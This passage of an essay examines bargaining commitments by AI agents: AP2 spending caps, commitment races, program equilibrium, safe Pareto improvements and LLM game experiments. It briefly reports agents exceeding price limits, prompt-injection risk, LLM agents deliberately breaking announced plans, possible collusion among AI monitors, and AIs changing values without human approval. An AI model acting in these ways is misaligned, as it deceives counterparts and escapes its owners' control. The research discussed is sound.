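| Permitted merchants | Merchant | Its own name on the list |
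| Maximum payment | Payment provider, card network and the merchant's payment processor | Nothing, unless it also handles the payment |

The checks run in ordinary code, because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from manipulating a language model. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) similarly recommends enforcing price caps outside the language model and separating tentative offers from binding ones. Early bargaining models sometimes agreed to prices beyond their limits. With these checks, if an agent exceeded its limit by agreeing to pay $220, the payment wouldn't go through.

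The mandate binds the agent much more tightly than it binds the shopper. After a rejected purchase, nothing in AP2 stops the shopper from signing a new mandate with a higher limit. Schelling's negotiator gained strength from a board that wouldn't meet for months, but an AP2 merchant that is unsure about an order can require the shopper to come back and approve it in person.

A cap is also less useful in bargaining when it is secret. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, agents must reveal only the conditions needed to check a purchase. This makes sense if the cap is the most the shopper would pay. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, when one sentence stating an agent's limit was added, every agreement was exactly at that limit.

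A shopper who wanted to use a cap like the bet in Schelling's house sale would set it below the most they would pay and show it to the seller. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $250 for sneakers that cost the merchant $150. If the merchant sees a $200 cap and believes it is final, it can still make a $50 profit by selling at $200. If the cap is hidden, the merchant may ask $220. The payment then fails, and the shopper loses a purchase they would have been willing to make at that price.

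Once the deal is done, the signatures bind both sides. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online orders that requires the buyer's side to sign the order the merchant has signed. If either side later changes the price, the other can prove it. The signatures work like an ordinary contract and don't help either side force a better price during the bargaining.

Retailers may design these limits differently. In October 2026, Walmart announced profiles for customers' AI agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The profiles, planned for November, would let customers set spending limits and withdraw an agent's access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026). If Walmart stores those limits itself, the seller would know the buyer's cap. That matters little while everyone pays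 the same posted price, but would matter a lot if agents started to bargain.

### Two fair rules and no sale

Limits can also prevent a sale that both sides would want, even when neither side is trying to get more than its share. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the product's value, and a buyer's agent that insists on a certain share. Each agent estimates the value from its own information. The owners choose the shares in advance and can't easily override the agents, so both rules are commitments.

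Suppose both shares are 20%. The seller's agent thinks the product is worth $120 to the buyer, so it charges 80% of that, or $96. The buyer's agent puts the value at $100 and will pay at most $80. There is no sale, even if the product costs only $50 to make and both owners would have been happy with $88. A sale requires that

(1 − share promised) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − share required) × buyer's estimate

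With these estimates, the seller would have to promise a third of the value instead of a fifth. The outcome is like the one where A and B each claim 70 of the 100, except that here both sides asked for the same split.

Evidence about the product's value might help resolve the disagreement, but proof that the seller followed its rule wouldn't, because the buyer's agent isn't rejecting the rule. If the agents shared what they knew and both valued the product at $110, the seller's price and the buyer's limit would both be $88. An AP2 mandate can't settle this kind of disagreement because it only proves what an owner authorized.

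Proving a rule does help when the buyer suspects the seller of breaking it. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller that can't prove its restraint remains free to charge high prices, so the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the estimated value. If the seller can prove it has committed to a lower price, the buyer demands only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. Brown and MacKay's fast firm similarly gains from its promise not to undercut.

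Xie's model also suggests that opening high may work less well between regular trading partners than it did in Project Deal. An offer above the buyer's limit, even a rejected one, makes later sales harder if the buyer can tell who made it. The paper has no data on agents, but it cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months.

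### Has any negotiator bound itself to win a concession?

The three tests give a different pattern for each system.

| | Takes a position first and holds it? | Reacts to the other side? | Does the other side learn of it and adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal agents | Some opened high, but nothing bound them to the price | Yes, by haggling | They answered each other's offers, but had no commitment to discover |
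| Pactum at Walmart | Walmart sets limits first; whether it keeps to them isn't public | Yes, by trading terms within the limits | Not public |
| AP2 spending cap | Yes, until it expires or the shopper signs another | No | Usually not, because the merchant doesn't see it |

None of these accounts describes a deployed negotiator that bound itself to force a concession. Walmart's limits come closest, but they would work this way only if suppliers knew roughly where the limits were and believed nobody at Walmart would move them. Some of the failed negotiations could have involved a standoff over such a commitment, but the published closing rates wouldn't show it.

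Walmart may also have little need for the tactic against small suppliers, whose contracts it could already end without notice. The clearest commitment in its negotiations was a concession its chatbot offered. Walmart bound itself to give 30 to 90 days' notice before ending a contract, and suppliers accepted later payment or gave discounts in return.

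## Would stronger agents race to commit first?

Some researchers worry that more capable AI systems will bind themselves too early in order to force concessions from each other. Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes this worry for agents that judge every action by its expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for it, even if it did nothing to provoke the threat. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to yield without retaliating. When two of these agents meet, each has an incentive to commit first, because the other will adapt to any commitment it learns about.

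An agent's position starts to influence others as soon as they can predict it, so clock time doesn't determine who commits first. One agent may work out what another will do long before they meet, for example by studying its code. An agent can also make many commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which roughly means keeping to the policy that looked best before it learned what others had done. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about each other before committing, but each one gains by committing early, while it still knows little.

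The result could be a clash that neither side wanted. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, which is two thirds of each side's maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and B to the Nash split, their claims add up to 116.7, and each has bound itself to fight what it sees as the other's bullying.

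Stronger agents would race to commit first only if several conditions hold at once. Committing first must give an agent an advantage, a clash must do serious harm, and the two sides must care little about later dealings. Each side must also be able to make a commitment that the other can see and that nobody, including the agent's owner, can easily undo.

### How do markets compare?

In pricing, the follower often does better than the leader. The table compares the example market from Brown and MacKay's model with the division of 100, listing A's payoff first. A firm that commits fixes its price at 1.14, and a flexible firm chooses its best response to its rival's price.

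| | Pricing | Dividing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither binds itself | 0.75, 0.75 | 50, 50 |
| Only A binds itself | 0.76, 0.82 | 70, 30 |
| Both bind themselves | 0.82, 0.82 | 0, 0 |

Neither firm has a reason to hurry, because each would rather follow than lead, and both earn more if both commit than if neither does. When two agents, A and B, divide 100, each wants to commit first. The incentives differ because a seller that commits to a high price gains at the buyers' expense and helps its rival, while A can get its extra 20 only from B. Pricing software that shows no hurry to commit might therefore behave quite differently in a contest over a fixed prize.

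Some markets are closer to such a contest. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, a firm that misreported its cost gained at its rival's expense, but if both misreported, each kept most of its original profit. Clashes between pricing programs also usually cost little, because someone can stop a price war or lost sales by changing a setting.

A more damaging clash can make agents less likely to race to commit. In the division of 100, agents that can't see each other's commitments clash 16 times in 100. If each lost 100 in a clash instead of getting nothing, they would clash fewer than 2 times in 100, because each would commit with a probability of only about 0.13. The risk of a clash restrains agents that estimate it correctly, but not an agent that is sure it is first.

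Sellers also meet repeatedly, so a firm that gives in to a demand today can expect the same demand tomorrow. Kokotajlo accepts that this usually restrains threats, since even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying. The restraint weakens when a single contest is worth more than everything that might follow, or when an agent doubts that anyone else will be around to exploit its reputation for weakness. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient, and that it can also sustain long, wasteful delays in bargaining.

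Rivals can often learn a repricer's rule from its prices, but its owner can edit the rule at any time. Capable AIs might be able to make commitments that are easier to check and harder to reverse. The April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the post. Faster verification would shorten the period in which this can happen, but it would also make committing first more valuable.

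Human override is the weakest of these comparisons, because an owner who wanted to win a race to commit would be tempted to give up this safeguard. In current markets, Zalando's managers could lower the software's prices, and people at Maersk approve the final contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which is a reason to delegate more to AI agents. It also warns about the consequences if the agent is wrong, as when a nuclear submarine's warning system gives a false alarm.

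### Programs that read each other

One proposal for avoiding the race is to let commitments refer to each other, so that nobody has to go first. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz suggested in 2004 that each player submit a program instead of a move, and that each program receive the other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

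In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the players submit programs that can read each other's code, the simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1.

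This program is brittle because it would defect if the other's code had a single extra space. A sturdier version searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have now formalized this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

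Choosing which programs to submit is a harder problem. In the division of 100, A's program could claim 70 if B's program accepts 30, and otherwise claim everything. B's program could accept 30 from that program and claim everything against any other. Neither side could then gain by switching, but similar programs would also support a split of 50 and 50, or 30 and 70. Each owner would still want to publish its preferred program first, so the owners would race to commit to programs instead of claims. Program equilibrium solves the prisoner's dilemma because both players agree on what would be an improvement, whereas here they prefer different splits.

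Programs may also be impossible to inspect fully, or may change after inspection, as *Conditional Recall* objects. Nobody can read a large language model's weights the way a programmer reads ten lines of code. But partial information might be enough for cooperation. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling language models how similar their opponent is to them can lead them to cooperate. This cooperation can harm others. Two sellers that cooperate are colluding against buyers, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems assigned to check each other's work could collude in the same way.

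### Can language models use readable strategies?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do what program equilibrium requires. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. On the original code, Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it worked through the problem first.

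Accidents could still be common at 88% accuracy. If two agents each misread the other 12% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them misreads the other about 23% of the time. The test was also easier than the real task, because the opponent's behavior was fixed. Newer models would probably score higher.

In a second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's color. Each run had ten rounds of programming, each followed by ten moves of play, and agents could study their opponent's previous code before writing a new version. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

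The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, and the agents relied more over time on how the opponent had behaved. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated evolution, with successful types of agent becoming more common. Either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, but plain payoff maximizers displaced both in the Coin Game.

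These results suggest that readable strategies are practical, but they don't test whether agents would race to commit first. Every agent could rewrite its program after ten moves, so no commitment was binding for long. And a player can't win a concession in a prisoner's dilemma by committing to defect, because the other player's best response is to defect too.

Announcing a plan in words commits an agent even less. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models plan privately, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Where deception was most common, agents had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be completely honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in payoffs appeared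 immediately and lasted all ten rounds. Keeping its word gives an agent no bargaining power if the other side assumes it is bluffing.

### Making a clash less harmful

If agents can't agree on who should yield, they might still agree to make a clash less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission, backed by an army, to decide whether to demand the territory. If both demand it, they go to war.

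The countries can instead tell their commissions to leave the army at home but treat a double demand as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one.

| | Original game | What the commissions are told | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
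| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should behave as before. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so both demand it 1 time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.00. Neither country has to predict who would have yielded or decide what is fair. Such an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning it leaves no side worse off however the agents would have played.

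But owners who know that a clash will be harmless have a reason to appoint more aggressive agents. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that bargain as they otherwise would but renegotiate if their claims clash, so that no agent does worse than if it had fully conceded. In the division of 100, two agents that both claimed 70 would then get at least 30 each instead of nothing. Suppose they get exactly 30. Claiming 70 now earns 70 against a flexible opponent and 30 against a committed one, while staying flexible earns 50 and 30. Both sides would claim 70 every time and get 30, which is less than the 42 each could expect without renegotiation.

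The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent offer the safety net only to a counterpart whose demands are no higher than they would have been without it. That would remove the incentive to claim more, but each agent would have to verify what the other would have demanded without the safety net. This might be possible with short, readable programs but would be much harder with a neural network. The Center treats verification as an open problem, along with the risk that agents will insist on different safe improvements and so recreate the original dispute.

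*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea by letting players pay each other. Its example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead construct an agreement that halves each player's payoff and then adds 2.5.

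| Original payoff | 5 | 3 | 1 | −9 (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payoff | 5 | 4 | 3 | −2 |

Each player still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so neither has a reason to play differently, and nobody does worse. Under the agreement, if neither player backs down, a lottery picks between a crash and a peaceful outcome, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that if an outside investor can buy a security tied to the result, safe improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

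A related proposal is to give an AI's successor a surrogate goal, which it cares about slightly more than its original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out that threat does less real harm. The Center warns that this may work only if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Leaving room to revise

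An agent could also commit less firmly. It might bind itself to claim 70, but drop to 50 if records show that the other side made its own claim before it could have seen this one. If both agents have this clause and their letters cross, they split the total evenly instead of getting nothing.

Schelling's warning about visible loopholes applies here, because an agent could pretend not to have seen the other's claim. The clause has to depend on records that both sides can check, such as when each received the other's message, and it should protect only agents that have also adopted it. Agents would still have a reason to hurry, since one whose claim arrives in time gets 70.

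A third party could hold such commitments for both sides. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to help language models cooperate, includes a mediator that acts for the players who delegate to it and chooses its actions based on which players have delegated. A mediator may have its own interests, as an advertising platform does when it sees bids before setting the final minimum price. Both sides would need a way to check that the mediator followed its rules.

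Rules that developers write can also be too rigid. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a ban on an AI changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. An AI might misuse any exception, but the Center expects this one to add very little risk because its conditions are narrow.

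### Would reputation or better reasoning prevent a race?

Today's language models don't usually demand as much as they can. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. One was the Nash demand game, which resembles the division of 100 except that neither player can commit first. Anthropic's models asked for 32–41% of the total, and when different models bargained with each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. In a group of games that included Chicken, 20 of the 25 models took very few risks.

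This restraint may not last. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. Some of the cooperation also depended on there being later rounds. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A single contest over a very large prize resembles the last round more than the earlier ones. The comparison between models is rough, because Affonso tested the strongest ones only once in each setting.

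Repetition can also prolong a conflict. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two agents that played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages. One defected in round 6 to test the other, and they then retaliated out of step. By round 20, both had given up on cooperation, and they defected until the end. In another game, where the agents could send messages, one explained its defection and both returned to cooperation in round 18. These are individual cases, but misunderstanding seems to have hurt the silent pair more than a lack of future rounds did.

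Kokotajlo argues that foreseeing the clash may not stop a smart agent from racing, because the pressure to commit acts before the agent has finished thinking. It may therefore be less wise when it commits than it later becomes. An agent can also bind itself permanently by changing its own code, which people can't do. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made the threat binding. Still, Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

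Neither side has settled whether stronger agents would race to commit first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an optimistic post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster. On the other side, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation, one of the main reasons to expect restraint.

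The two camps are closer than they may seem. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, and worries mainly that earlier AIs or their developers will make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about them, even when given a lot of background material. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments of this kind. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems learn to reason well about such commitments before their owners let them make irreversible ones.
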